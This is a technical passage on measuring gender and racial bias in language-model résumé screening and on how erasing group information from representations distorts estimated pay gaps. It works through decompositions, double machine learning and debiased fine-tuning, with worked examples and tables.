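Names may account for less than half of a gap. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five language models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher average estimates in both recruiter roles, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the résumé versions also contained stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

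The researchers separated the two kinds of cue by combining each gender's name, honorific and pronouns with each gender's descriptions in 300 of the résumés. The effects of the two cues add up to the whole gap. The table shows how much each raised the estimate in the role of an ordinary recruiter, as a percentage of the average for the female versions.

| Model | Male name, honorific and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions | Both |
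|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4 (not significant) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

Hiding the name would therefore leave a substantial gap in all four models. That gap may not all be unfair, because some of the descriptions, such as "business leader", could be relevant to the job. Telling the models to look only at the name, with the full résumé still in the prompt, widened the gap in eight of ten cases.

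These salary estimates favoured men, while the interview decisions in Karvonen and Marks's experiments favoured women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found both patterns in older models. For the same résumé, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman, but most of them offered her less pay. Neither asking the models for reasons nor adding a statement about diversity and fairness reliably reduced the differences. An edit that equalises interview rates may therefore leave a pay gap unchanged or widen it, so developers need to test every output they plan to use.

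### What swap tests miss

A name swap leaves the rest of the career unchanged, so it cannot detect the effect of a rule like the one against career breaks. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, designed a test that can. They generated 60,884 résumés in which education, experience, names and addresses vary with gender, race and age roughly as they do in the US population. They then split the effect of gender or race on a model's score into three parts:

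total effect = effect through qualifications + effect through names and addresses + direct effect

In 53 of 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and attribute, both of the first two parts were significant. In six, the total was near zero only because the direct effect cancelled out the other two parts. The split depends on someone's judgement about which features count as qualifications. Whether a gap that runs through those features is acceptable is partly a legal question. The direct effect is also hard to interpret. It was significant in 49 of the 80 cases in which the résumé did not state or show the person's group. A model that sees only a résumé must get its information from something in it, so the direct effect may reflect details of names that the statistical analysis grouped together.

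Swapping names also leaves other group cues in place. Tan and colleagues found that one model recovered ethnicity mainly from the languages on a résumé and gender mainly from the activities. Chen and Xiao gave every résumé the same language entry and varied only the text about activities and interests. Nine models still identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time on average, and always when the cues were explicit. With the faintest cues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models. But these cues changed suitability scores by less than 0.13 points out of 100, so the models could recognise them without giving them much weight.

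Editing activations has a similar limitation, because it changes only the component along the chosen direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the group means were (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), and the first coordinate varied twice as much as the second. Dividing by the standard deviations makes u point along (1, 1), and the edit moves the means to (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). The means still differ, so the edit does not achieve linear erasure, and later layers could use the remaining difference. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that pushing activations along a direction associated with expertise changed hiring rates. A name that shifted activations along such a direction could affect the decision even after the race component had been set to a fixed value. But the study found no significant differences in hiring rates between groups, so this is only a possibility.

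Separate tests for race and gender can miss a bias against a combination of the two. Suppose a model selects 60% of Black women and White men for interviews but only 40% of Black men and White women. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 50% for each race and each gender, so neither test shows a gap. Real biases can also affect a combination. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier audit of résumé search in which Black men fared worst. The edit by Karvonen and Marks uses one direction for race and one for gender, each averaged over the other attribute, so neither is designed to capture what is specific to Black men. They suggest editing a larger set of directions to cover such cases.

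## How removing group information distorts an estimated group gap

Economists use the same kind of representation as hiring models to estimate how much less women earn than men with similar careers. The representation serves as a summary of each person's career. Removing group information from it changes the estimated gap, because women and men tend to have different careers.

### Splitting a pay gap in two

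The usual tool is the *Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition*. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa devised it in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version in 1973. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) be the average pay of women and men with characteristics x. Then

raw gap = unexplained gap + explained part

- raw gap = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0]
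- unexplained gap = E[μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) | A = 1]
- explained part = E[μ₀(X) | A = 1] − E[μ₀(X) | A = 0]

The unexplained part of the pay gap is the difference in pay between women and men with the same characteristics. The explained part is the gap that would remain if employers paid everyone at men's rates.

Take equal numbers of men and women in two types of job.

| | In high-paid jobs | In low-paid jobs | Average pay |
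|---|---|---|---:|
| Men | 60%, earning 30 | 40%, earning 20 | 26 |
| Women | 40%, earning 29 | 60%, earning 19 | 23 |

The raw gap is −3. At men's rates, women would average 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24, which is 2 less than men, so the explained part is −2. Women actually average 1 less than that, so the unexplained gap is −1. Using women's rates as the standard would give the same split here, because women earn 1 less in both types of job. If the pay difference varied between job types, the two standards could give different splits.

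### Why removal leaves nothing explained

Job type predicts sex in this example. Guessing "man" for everyone in a high-paid job and "woman" for everyone else is right 60% of the time, so complete group removal has to delete job type. The analyst can then compare only the average woman with the average man, and the whole gap of −3 appears unexplained, which is three times the true difference between women and men in the same type of job.

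The same thing happens with any data. Under marginal invariance, p(z | A = 1) and p(z | A = 0) are the same distribution, so

explained part = Σ_z μ₀(z) · p(z | A = 1) − Σ_z μ₀(z) · p(z | A = 0) = 0

The proof works for any function μ₀, so neither a better pay model nor more data can recover the explained part.

Linear erasure also makes the explained part zero in the most common form of the decomposition, which fits a linear regression μ₀(z) = b + wᵀz to men's pay. The explained part is then wᵀ(E[Z | A = 1] − E[Z | A = 0]), and *LEACE* proves that linear erasure makes the group means equal. A nonlinear pay model might still give a nonzero explained part if the groups differ in spread, but it would not necessarily be the right size.

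Class-conditional invariance has this problem too. For a yes-or-no outcome, it forces the odds ratio between the groups at every value of Z to equal the ratio in the whole population. Among the 200 job applicants from earlier, men's odds of being qualified are four times women's overall, among the selected, and among the rejected. Measured in odds, the representation explains none of the gap, no matter how much of it the original input could have explained.

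Partial removal can also move much of the explained part into the unexplained gap. The size of the explained part can't exceed the range of μ₀(z) multiplied by the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z. In the pay example, the best probe is 60% accurate, so the distance is 0.2 and the limit is 10 × 0.2 = 2, which equals the size of the explained part. If an edit records the wrong job type for a random fifth of people, the best probe's accuracy falls only from 60% to 56%. But the explained part shrinks from −2 to −0.7, so about two thirds of it moves into the unexplained gap.

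### The bias as a product of two errors

Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations*, give an exact formula for the error that comes from replacing the full input with a representation. Let θ be the unexplained gap given the full input X, and θ_Z the unexplained gap given only Z. Then

θ − θ_Z = E[(μ_A(X) − μ_A(Z)) · (α_A(X) − α_A(Z))]

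The first factor is the error in the outcome model, meaning how far the average pay of similar people changes when "similar" refers to Z instead of X. The second is the error in the *balancing weights*, α. These weights turn average pay into the unexplained gap by making the men resemble the women. If p is the share of women and e(x) is the propensity, here the probability that someone with characteristics x is a woman, the weights are

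- for women: α₁(x) = 1/p
- for men: α₀(x) = −(1/p) · e(x) / (1 − e(x))

A man therefore counts for more if his characteristics are common among women. In the pay example, there are 40 women for every 60 men in high-paid jobs, so each of those men has a weight of −2 × 40/60 = −1.33. In low-paid jobs, there are 60 women for every 40 men, so each man has a weight of −2 × 60/40 = −3. After the edit deletes job type, every man has a weight of −2. Women have a weight of 2 both before and after the edit, so they contribute nothing to the bias.

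| Men in | Share of all people | Error in pay | Error in weight | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High-paid jobs | 30% | 30 − 26 = 4 | −1.33 − (−2) = 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Low-paid jobs | 20% | 20 − 26 = −6 | −3 − (−2) = −1 | 6 |

The average product is 0.3 × 2.67 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. This matches the true gap of −1 minus the estimate of −3.

Vafa and colleagues define the bias with the opposite sign, as the estimate minus the truth, which gives −2 here. The formula in their main text lacks the minus sign this definition needs, so it would give +2, but their appendix has the correct sign.

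The bias is a product of the errors in predicting pay and group membership, so a representation can have some error in both and still give a good estimate. Halving both errors cuts the largest possible bias to a quarter. Removing job type biases the estimate so much because the errors in predicted pay and in the weights occur for the same men.

### What a representation can safely discard

The formula gives two conditions under which discarding information causes no bias:

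- **It is irrelevant to the outcome given the rest.** If men's expected pay is the same with or without the information, μ₀(X) = μ₀(Z) and the pay error is zero for every man.
- **It is irrelevant to group membership given the rest.** If the information doesn't change the probability that someone is a woman, e(X) = e(Z) and the weights stay correct.

A representation of a résumé can drop some details without distorting the estimated pay gap between women and men. It can drop a mention of ballet, which may well indicate a woman, if men who mention it earn the same as other men with the same career. It can also drop night work, which may raise pay, if women and men with the same career are equally likely to work nights. Dropping parental leave can distort the estimate, because leave may predict both sex and pay even among people with otherwise similar careers. The resulting errors could cancel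 out on average, but an analyst has no reason to expect that.

Complete group removal rarely meets either condition. It gives everyone the same propensity, so the weights stay correct only if the original input contained no group information. Men's expected pay stays correct only if its average was already the same for both groups, which means the true explained part was zero. In both cases the raw gap was already the right answer, and the analyst didn't need a representation.

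The conditions also show how little information a representation has to keep. Some of the relevant work is about causal effects, but it applies here too. As Vafa and colleagues point out, the unexplained gap has the same mathematical form as the average effect of a treatment on those who receive it. This is true even if the gap is not a causal effect.

In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) study questions such as whether a polite email gets a faster reply. They prove that an analyst can replace the whole text with two numbers: the expected outcome if the text has a given property, and the expected outcome if it doesn't. For a pay gap, these would be the expected pay of a woman and of a man with a given career. If ballet made no difference to pay, it would affect neither number, so the replacement would leave it out.

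Aradillas Fernández and colleagues note that a representation that keeps the propensity introduces no bias into the estimated gap, however poorly it predicts the outcome, so a single number can be enough. In the pay example, the propensity is 0.4 in high-paid jobs and 0.6 in low-paid ones, so it identifies the job type. The information that best predicts group membership is therefore sufficient for estimating the gap, but group removal is designed to delete it.

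An analyst who has only the representation can't reliably check either condition. Checking them requires estimating pay and propensity from the full input, which is the difficult task the representation was meant to avoid.

### How dropping a group cue can help

Keeping everything that predicts the group causes a different problem. The unexplained gap compares each woman with men who share her characteristics, so such men have to exist. This condition, called *overlap*, requires the propensity e(x) to be below 1 for every x. If the input includes pronouns, the propensity is close to 1 for nearly all women, and there are hardly any men to compare them with. Dropping the pronouns brings the propensity back to 0.4 or 0.6 in the pay example, and causes no bias if pronouns don't predict men's pay within a job.

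A cue to group membership can make an estimated gap much less precise even if it doesn't identify everyone's group. Suppose that in each type of job 95% of women and 5% of men list a certain hobby, and that the hobby has nothing to do with pay. An analyst who reweights the men to match the women on job and hobby puts 95% of the weight on the 5% of men who list it. The effective number of men in a weighted average is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each man's weight. Here it is about 47 for every 1,000 men in the data. Matching on job alone raises it to 857 without adding bias.

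Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, link overlap to probe accuracy. If R is the error rate of the best possible probe, then for any threshold t below one half,

share of people with a propensity between t and 1 − t ≤ R / t

For anyone whose propensity is between t and 1 − t, even the best guess about their group is wrong with probability at least t. So if the best probe is wrong for 1% of people, at most 10% can have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. When a probe is very accurate, the comparison may therefore rest on few people.

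Analysts can also restore overlap by leaving people out. Vafa and colleagues kept only workers whose estimated propensity was between 0.01 and 0.99. The estimate then no longer covers people whose careers are almost unique to one sex, whereas dropping an irrelevant cue keeps everyone in the comparison.

### Erasing everything or only the cue

Neubrander and colleagues compared the two kinds of removal in a simulation with a known true effect of 0.5. They generated documents from a mixture of topics. Two topics contained the words that revealed whether a document belonged to the treatment or control group, while the others could be related to both treatment and outcome. They then estimated the effect in 1,000 simulated datasets, using the topics as control variables. The table shows the average bias of three estimators, which predict outcomes, reweight documents by propensity, or do both.

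| Control variables | Bias, outcome model | Bias, reweighting | Bias, both | Propensities outside 0.1–0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 | – |
| All topics | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 99.98% |
| All topics, after LEACE | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.110 | about 0% |
| Topics without the revealing words | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.7% |

LEACE produced almost perfect overlap but the same bias as no adjustment. The proof for linear decompositions predicts this result, since the estimators used linear and logistic regression. Good overlap is therefore no evidence that the control variables are adequate. For the outcome model, leaving the revealing words in was much less harmful than LEACE, though it doubled the variance of the estimates compared with deleting those words.

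Deleting the revealing words worked best, but the simulation favored this method because a known set of words defined the treatment, and such words are harder to identify in real text. Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson (2022), in *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference*, call this kind of preprocessing *text distillation* and also found in simulations that it reduced bias. In a second test, Neubrander and colleagues used about 13,500 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, and the treatment was whether the reviews contained positive or negative words. They hid those words while fine-tuning a language model and added a penalty on extreme propensities. For a yes-or-no outcome, the bias fell from 0.151 to 0.029 when other features of the reviews influenced the outcome weakly, but only from 0.235 to 0.100 when they influenced it strongly.

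The same test suggests that the two-number summary proposed by Gui and Veitch is hard to learn in practice. With the positive and negative words left in the text, only 2% to 6% of their method's propensities fell between 0.1 and 0.9. The model had apparently kept the revealing words, even though in theory it could drop them.

For a pay gap, names and pronouns are the closest equivalent of the revealing words. An analyst can delete them from a résumé before computing the representation and keep the jobs, dates and qualifications. A projection applied to the finished representation can't separate these cues from career information, because it removes whatever differs between the groups on average, including differences in careers.

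### When erasing a confounder is the right aim

A *confounder* is a variable related to both of the things an analyst is comparing, as job type is related to sex and pay. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) use LEACE to erase confounders from text embeddings (representations of whole documents). They report large improvements in finding documents with similar content in collections that mix several sources or languages. Without erasure, documents tended to cluster by source, so senators' tweets about immigration were separated from bills about immigration.

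They tested ten embedding models. With one small model and a mixture of bills, executive orders and newspaper articles, the share of documents in their cluster's main policy category rose from 27% to 41% after they erased the source. In one search across languages, the share of documents whose counterpart ranked first rose from 18% to 83%. Performance on unrelated benchmarks didn't get worse.

This success doesn't extend to estimating pay gaps. People searching for similar documents don't need to know the source, but estimating a pay gap requires comparing people in the same type of job, which is impossible once job type is erased. "Deconfounding" a representation in the sense of Fan and colleagues can therefore create the bias that economists try to avoid by controlling for confounders.

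Even in document search, erasure can remove real differences in content. Fan and colleagues assume in their model that content and source are uncorrelated, and they warn that the edit may distort content when the two are correlated. If senators tweet about immigration more often than they write bills about it, LEACE still gives tweets and bills the same average embedding. A researcher who compared the topics of tweets and bills using these averages would find no difference, for the same reason that the explained part of a pay gap disappears.

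### Tests with film reviews and chest X-rays

A representation usually has to keep the right information, but the analyst also has to extract it. Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, tested this with 768-number BERT representations of film reviews and 1,024-number representations of children's chest X-rays from a pretrained image model. They simulated a treatment with a true effect of 2. Children with pneumonia had a 70% chance of receiving it and the others 30%. Pneumonia also lowered the outcome, so comparing treated and untreated children directly made the treatment look worse than it was. For the reviews, positive sentiment took the place of pneumonia.

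The researchers gave the estimators only the representations, not the diagnosis or sentiment. One type of estimator predicted only the outcome. The other, *double machine learning*, predicted both the outcome and the treatment, then related the errors in one prediction to the errors in the other. The researchers tried both types with ordinary linear models, the lasso (a linear model that sets many coefficients to zero) and random forests, which combine many decision trees.

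On the film reviews, only double machine learning with ordinary linear models recovered the true effect. Using the lasso or random forests instead left a negative bias, as did every estimator that predicted the outcome alone. Results on the X-rays were similar, although even the best estimator was somewhat biased. The estimators that failed all used representations from which another method could recover most or all of the missing information, so the bias came from estimation rather than from what the representations had discarded.

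Schulte and colleagues attribute the failures to how neural networks store information. Rotating a network's representation changes no predictions if the next layer compensates, so a feature such as pneumonia need not occupy a single coordinate. The lasso works well when only a few coordinates matter, and decision trees split the data on one coordinate at a time, so rotation can hurt both. It doesn't affect ordinary linear models.

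In a harder version, the treatment and outcome depended on five features that a second neural network had extracted from the representation. Estimates using random forests were again strongly biased. Those using neural networks had little bias with either type of estimator, but only double machine learning gave confidence intervals of a realistic width. Most of these comparisons used five simulation runs, though another 200 runs on the X-rays supported the results for double machine learning.

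The estimates also depended on pretraining. When the researchers trained image networks from scratch on 500 X-rays, the estimates had a clear negative bias, and using all 3,769 images didn't remove it. The pretrained representation gave unbiased estimates in the same comparison. This is encouraging for wage surveys, which are also small, but the simulations were an easy case. Every child had a 30% or 70% chance of treatment, which guaranteed overlap, and the X-rays contained no direct cue to who was treated.

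Removal would have failed even here, because the chance of treatment depended on the X-ray only through the diagnosis. Each coordinate's covariance with treatment was therefore 0.4 times its covariance with pneumonia. Erasing treatment with LEACE would also have erased pneumonia, and a linear adjustment would have given the same biased estimate as no adjustment.

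## Fine-tuning a model to estimate a group gap

A pay-gap estimate needs career information that group removal deliberately deletes and that ordinary fine-tuning can lose by accident. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues published three debiased fine-tuning methods in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. All three start from the pretrained CAREER model and fine-tune it on wage survey data.

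### Why training on pay alone is not enough

The bias from using a representation can't exceed the typical error in predicted pay times the typical error in the balancing weights. Training on pay reduces only the first of these errors. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues show this by splitting the lowest squared error that any pay model can reach using Z:

E[(Y − μ_A(Z))²] = E[(Y − μ_A(X))²] + E[(μ_A(X) − μ_A(Z))²]

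The first term on the right is the variation in pay that the full history cannot predict. The second is the squared pay error. Neither term includes the weights, so a model can have a low loss while its representation gives badly wrong weights.

Suppose that 90% of women and 10% of men have a certain career feature, and that it lowers log pay by 0.05 (about 5% of pay) for both groups. Dropping the feature from the representation raises the squared error by 0.05² × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.0002. This is about a thousandth of the total error of the wage models described below, so training could easily leave the feature out. But the feature explains a pay difference of 0.05 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.04, so without it the estimate of the unexplained gap is about four percentage points too large.

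### Training the model to predict gender

*Multi-task fine-tuning* adds the second error to the objective. The model predicts both pay and gender from the same representation, and training minimises

Σᵢ [(Yᵢ − μ_Aᵢ(Zᵢ))² + β · L_A(e(Zᵢ), Aᵢ)], where Zᵢ = g(Xᵢ)

Here L_A is the cross-entropy loss for predicting gender, and β sets its weight. The network has the same parts as in adversarial group removal, but the sign of the L_A term is reversed, which trains the encoder to make gender easier to predict.

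A model that predicted either target as well as the full history does would avoid bias, but a small survey rarely has enough data to train one. Training on both targets encourages the model to keep the features they share, which may be few enough to learn from a small survey.

*Projection fine-tuning* has the same aim but does not need β. It trains the representation to predict pay until the error on held-out data stops falling, then trains it to predict gender until that error stops falling, and repeats. Vafa and colleagues stopped after the second round of training on pay because the loss got worse after that.

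Both methods deliberately produce a representation from which a probe could easily identify gender. That is useful for measuring a pay gap, but an employer who reused the representation to screen job applicants would give the screening model easy access to the applicants' gender.

### Modelling the gap directly

*Difference-based fine-tuning* trains a representation to predict the pay gap itself. Let m(x) be the average pay of everyone with history x, and let τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) be the gap between women and men with that history. Then

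E[Y | X, A] − m(X) = (A − e(X)) · τ(X)

In the earlier pay example, women hold 40% of the high-paid jobs and earn 29 there, while men earn 30, so the average pay m is 29.6. Men earn 0.4 more than m, and their A − e(X) is −0.4. Women earn 0.6 less than m, and their A − e(X) is 0.6. Dividing the difference from m by A − e(X) gives the gap of −1 for both groups.

The method uses this relationship in four steps:

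1. Fine-tune one copy of CAREER to predict pay without being told anyone's gender. This gives m̂.
2. Fine-tune a second copy to predict gender. This gives ê.
3. Freeze both and fine-tune a third copy, with representation Z and output τ̂(Z), to minimise the average of [(Y − m̂) − (A − ê) · τ̂(Z)]².
4. Average τ̂(Z) over the women in the data.

Statisticians call the objective in the third step the *R-learner*. It helps when the gap follows a simpler pattern than pay does. In the pay example, pay differs by 10 between the two types of job, but the gap is −1 in both, so the third copy would need to learn only one number. Its representation could leave out job type, because m̂ and ê already account for it. However, errors in m̂ and ê carry over into the estimated gap. The third copy also doesn't predict pay or gender, so an analyst can't check its output against either.

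### When confidence intervals are valid

Vafa and colleagues prove a theorem about a form of double machine learning, which estimates the unexplained gap as

(1/N₁) Σᵢ [Aᵢ − (1 − Aᵢ) · ê(Zᵢ) / (1 − ê(Zᵢ))] · (Yᵢ − μ̂₀(Zᵢ))

N₁ is the number of women. Each woman contributes the difference between her pay and the pay that the model μ̂₀ predicts for a man with the same representation. The estimator then corrects for mistakes in μ̂₀ using the men's prediction errors, weighted so that the men resemble the women.

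The theorem requires the following as the number of people, n, grows:

1. The bias from information missing in the representation shrinks faster than 1/√n.
2. The error of the pay model times the error of the propensity model shrinks faster than 1/√n. Each error is the distance from the best prediction that Z allows, and each must itself shrink to zero.
3. The representation settles down, so that further data barely change the estimate through it.
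4. The analyst fits the representation and both models on different people from those in the sum above. In practice this means *cross-fitting*: splitting the data into folds and making the predictions for each fold with models trained on the others.
5. Every propensity stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, and errors in predicted pay have an upper limit.

The error of the estimate then follows a normal distribution in large samples, and the usual confidence intervals are valid. With 10,000 people, 1/√n is 0.01. Two models each off by 0.05 would add an error of about 0.0025, which is small by comparison.

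The first two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Using the full career history as the representation would satisfy the first automatically, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the years worked, so no survey is large enough to learn pay and propensity from full histories. A short representation makes both easier to learn but may omit something important. Pretraining helps because the model has already learned from résumés which histories are alike.

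The theorem gives the conditions a representation must meet, but it does not prove that any of the three methods meets them. An analyst also cannot check the first condition from the representation alone.

### Tests with known gaps

Nobody knows the true unexplained gap in a real survey, so Vafa and colleagues tested their methods on partly simulated data. They used a much larger network than CAREER to turn each real career history into a list of features. They then generated gender from half of the features and pay from half, with a known gap. They varied the overlap so that the two halves shared none, half or all of their features.

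The main text mentions 400 simulations, but the appendix lists 27 settings with ten datasets each, which makes 270. The 2024 version gives 400 throughout, so the 400 in the later version is probably left over from it.

Each row of the table averages the appendix results over nine settings. Higher scores are better, and a positive score means that the squared error in the estimated gap is smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning.

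| Features in common | Linear regression | Multi-task | Projection | Difference-based |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Half | −0.19 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| All | −0.40 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The benefit is largest when gender and pay depend on the same features, as the bias formula predicts. When they share none, there is less bias to remove. Multi-task fine-tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in four of those nine settings, and projection did worse in two. The claim that all three methods consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning therefore holds for the averages in the lower two rows, but not for every setting.

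These scores come from a simpler estimator that averages the predicted difference μ̂₁(Z) − μ̂₀(Z) over the women. The double machine learning estimator did slightly worse. Its weights vary widely when propensities are hard to estimate, and in a sample this size the extra noise can outweigh the reduction in bias.

### The gender wage gap in a survey

The real data came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics for 1990 to 2019 and covered employees aged 25 to 64. Trimming observations with extreme propensities left 77,098 of 91,568. Vafa and colleagues gave every method the standard variables, such as education, experience, industry and broad occupation, and also gave the fine-tuned models each person's job history.

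The table shows women's pay as a share of men's, adjusted for the characteristics each method used. The R² columns show how well each model predicted pay and gender for people outside its training data.

| Method | Pay ratio | Pay R² | Gender R² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No adjustment | 0.775 | – | – |
| Linear regression on standard variables | 0.886 | 0.428 | 0.137 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 0.515 | 0.510 |
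| Multi-task | 0.907 | 0.468 | 0.514 |
| Projection | 0.904 | 0.503 | 0.513 |
| Difference-based | 0.934 | – | – |

In the last estimate, women earned 93.4% as much as men with the same recorded career. In logs, the standard variables explain 53% of the raw gap, and using full career histories raises that share to between 60% and 73%.

The two R² values for ordinary fine-tuning come from separate models, one trained on pay and the other on gender. Multi-task and projection fine-tuning each used a single model for both, which predicted gender about as well as the model trained only on gender. Multi-task fine-tuning lost much of the accuracy on pay, while projection lost little. The survey results don't include a pay ratio for ordinary fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the debiasing itself changed the estimate.

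A version of CAREER trained only on the survey, without pretraining, reached an R² of 0.462 for pay and 0.424 for gender, well below the pretrained version. Newer models may do better. In *LABOR-LLM*, Athey, Brunborg and colleagues converted survey records into text resembling résumés and fine-tuned large language models on it. The resulting model predicted people's occupations better than all earlier models, including CAREER. Predicting occupations better does not guarantee a better estimate of a pay gap, for the same reason that predicting pay well does not.

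The parts of a career that account for the improvement are hard to identify. Vafa and colleagues grouped similar histories into clusters and added the 15 most informative clusters to a simpler pay model. These clusters included managers who had once been secretaries or bookkeepers, 79% of whom were women. But adding the clusters raised the simpler model's R² only from about 0.455 to 0.457, compared with 0.515 for CAREER, so most of what CAREER learned about pay has no simple description yet.

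Work history explained more of the gap for older workers. Adjusting for it barely changed the ratio among those aged 25 to 34, as one would expect for people with short careers. Work history also explained more of the gap in later years, but the later surveys contain longer histories, so the increase may not reflect a change in the labour market.

### Why the three estimates disagree

The projection and difference-based estimates differ by 0.030, although each has a standard error of about 0.001. Those standard errors come from resampling the people in the test data while keeping the fitted models fixed, so they leave out the variation from fine-tuning again on a different sample. They also don't measure bias.

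The paper's results changed between versions as the models changed. The first version used the same survey but a different pretraining task and fewer copies of the model, and all three methods gave a ratio of 0.909. In the later version, two estimates differed from that by 0.005 or less, and the difference-based estimate differed by 0.025. The occupations in which history explained least also changed, from doctors and lawyers to computer-related jobs.

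The choice of estimator adds further uncertainty. Double machine learning gives ratios of 0.902 for multi-task and 0.900 for projection, close to the simpler estimates but with larger standard errors (0.012 and 0.008). For linear regression, it gives a ratio of 0.868 with a standard error of 0.017. The theorem covers these estimates but not the more precise ones in the table. It also does not cover the 0.934 for the difference-based representation, because Vafa and colleagues did not apply double machine learning to that representation.

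They preferred the difference-based estimate because it scored best on what they call the *R-learner metric*. This is the average of [(Y − m̂) − (A − ê) · τ̂]² on held-out data, where m̂ and ê come from ordinary fine-tuning. If m̂ and ê are correct, an error in τ̂ raises the metric by

E[e(X) · (1 − e(X)) · (τ̂(X) − τ(X))²]

A lower score therefore means a more accurate estimate of the gap, but in this survey the metric can barely distinguish the candidates. If the difference-based estimate were exactly right, the projection estimate would be off by 0.033 on the log scale. Since e(1 − e) is at most 0.25, an error of that size for everyone would raise the metric by less than 0.0003. The metric is about 0.183, nearly all of it from unpredictable variation in pay. The two methods' scores differed by 0.0004, with a standard error of 0.00025, which is not significant.

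The simulations also give only moderate support for the metric. For each dataset, Vafa and colleagues calculated the correlation between the metric and the true error across five methods. The average correlation was 0.49 when gender and pay depended on the same features, 0.26 when half the features were shared and 0.07 when none were. The metric may favour the difference-based method, which minimises the same formula during training. If m̂ and ê share a mistake in training and testing, the method can score well by reproducing it.

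The survey supports the claim that career history explains more of the gap than the standard variables do, because every method gives that result. The survey does not show whether the ratio is nearer 0.90 or 0.93.

### Valid intervals for a tuned representation

The unexplained gap depends on which characteristics the representation keeps. If an analyst tunes the representation on the same survey used to estimate the gap, a different sample could therefore change both the estimate and the quantity it estimates. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues offer three ways to handle this.

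| Approach | How the tuning works | Condition on the tuning | Data left for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu | Fix the whole procedure in advance, then tune separately for pay and for the weights in each training fold | The fitted models quickly approach the best the procedure can express | All |
| Joint loss | Tune one representation for pay and the weights together in each training fold | The fitted models settle down, at any speed | All |
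| Double selection | Tune one representation for pay and one for the weights on a separate sample, then freeze both and use them together | None | The rest of the sample |

Double selection is the most robust because the representation is already fixed when estimation begins. It also limits both errors, since the combined representation predicts pay at least as well as the half tuned for pay and gives weights at least as accurate as those from the other half. Setting aside 20% of the sample raises standard errors by about 12%, and setting aside 50% raises them by about 41%. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues recommend double selection for large samples with heavy or unstable tuning, and the joint loss for moderate samples with light, stable tuning. The spread of the wage estimates suggests that the tuning was unstable.

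The joint loss resembles the one used in multi-task fine-tuning, with two changes. One is to divide each loss by a fixed scale, calculated before tuning. Otherwise the balance between the losses depends on the units. Measuring pay in cents instead of dollars would multiply its squared error by 10,000 and make the other loss negligible.

The other change is to train on the weights themselves, because cross-entropy is a poor measure of errors in them. Raising a propensity from 0.95 to 0.98 hardly affects the cross-entropy, but it raises the odds that determine a man's weight from 19 to 49. If w(Z) is the size of that weight and p is the share of women, the loss for a pay gap is

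(1 − p) · E[w(Z)² | A = 0] − 2 · E[w(Z) | A = 1]

The minimum is at w = e(Z) / (p · (1 − e(Z))), the correct weight given Z. The analyst can therefore learn the weights without first estimating propensities.

Even with a good representation, the fitted pay model and the fitted weights may be wrong for the same people. *Pragmatic Deeply Debiased ML* (2026) proposes estimating the resulting bias. A strong model learns to predict the remaining errors in the outcome from many characteristics, summarizing those characteristics in one or a few numbers per person. The method then uses an independent sample to check whether people with similar numbers have both mispredicted outcomes and wrong weights. In a wage survey, this check might find that the pay model underpredicts pay for former engineers and the weights also underrepresent them.

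### Bounding the effect of lost information

All three approaches give valid intervals for the gap that remains after adjusting for the representation. Those intervals also cover the gap given the full career history only if the missing information hardly matters. When an analyst can't defend that assumption, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues recommend a *sensitivity analysis*, which calculates how far the estimate could move. They write the bias as

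θ − θ_Z = ρ · C_Y · C_D · S

θ is the unexplained gap given the full history and θ_Z the gap given the representation. The other terms are:

- S, the square root of E[(Y − μ_A(Z))²] · E[α_A(Z)²], which the analyst can estimate from the data. It grows when pay is hard to predict or when a few men carry very large weights.
- C_Y², the share of the remaining variation in pay that the lost information would explain.
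- C_D², the mean squared change in the weights if the lost information were restored, divided by the mean square of the current weights.
- ρ, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the errors in pay and in the weights coincide.

Suppose S is 1.4 for log pay, and the analyst believes that C_Y² and C_D² are each at most 0.01. In the worst case, with ρ equal to 1 or −1, the size of the bias is 1.4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.014. If the estimated gap is −0.10, the true gap could then be anywhere from −0.114 to −0.086, before allowing for sampling error.

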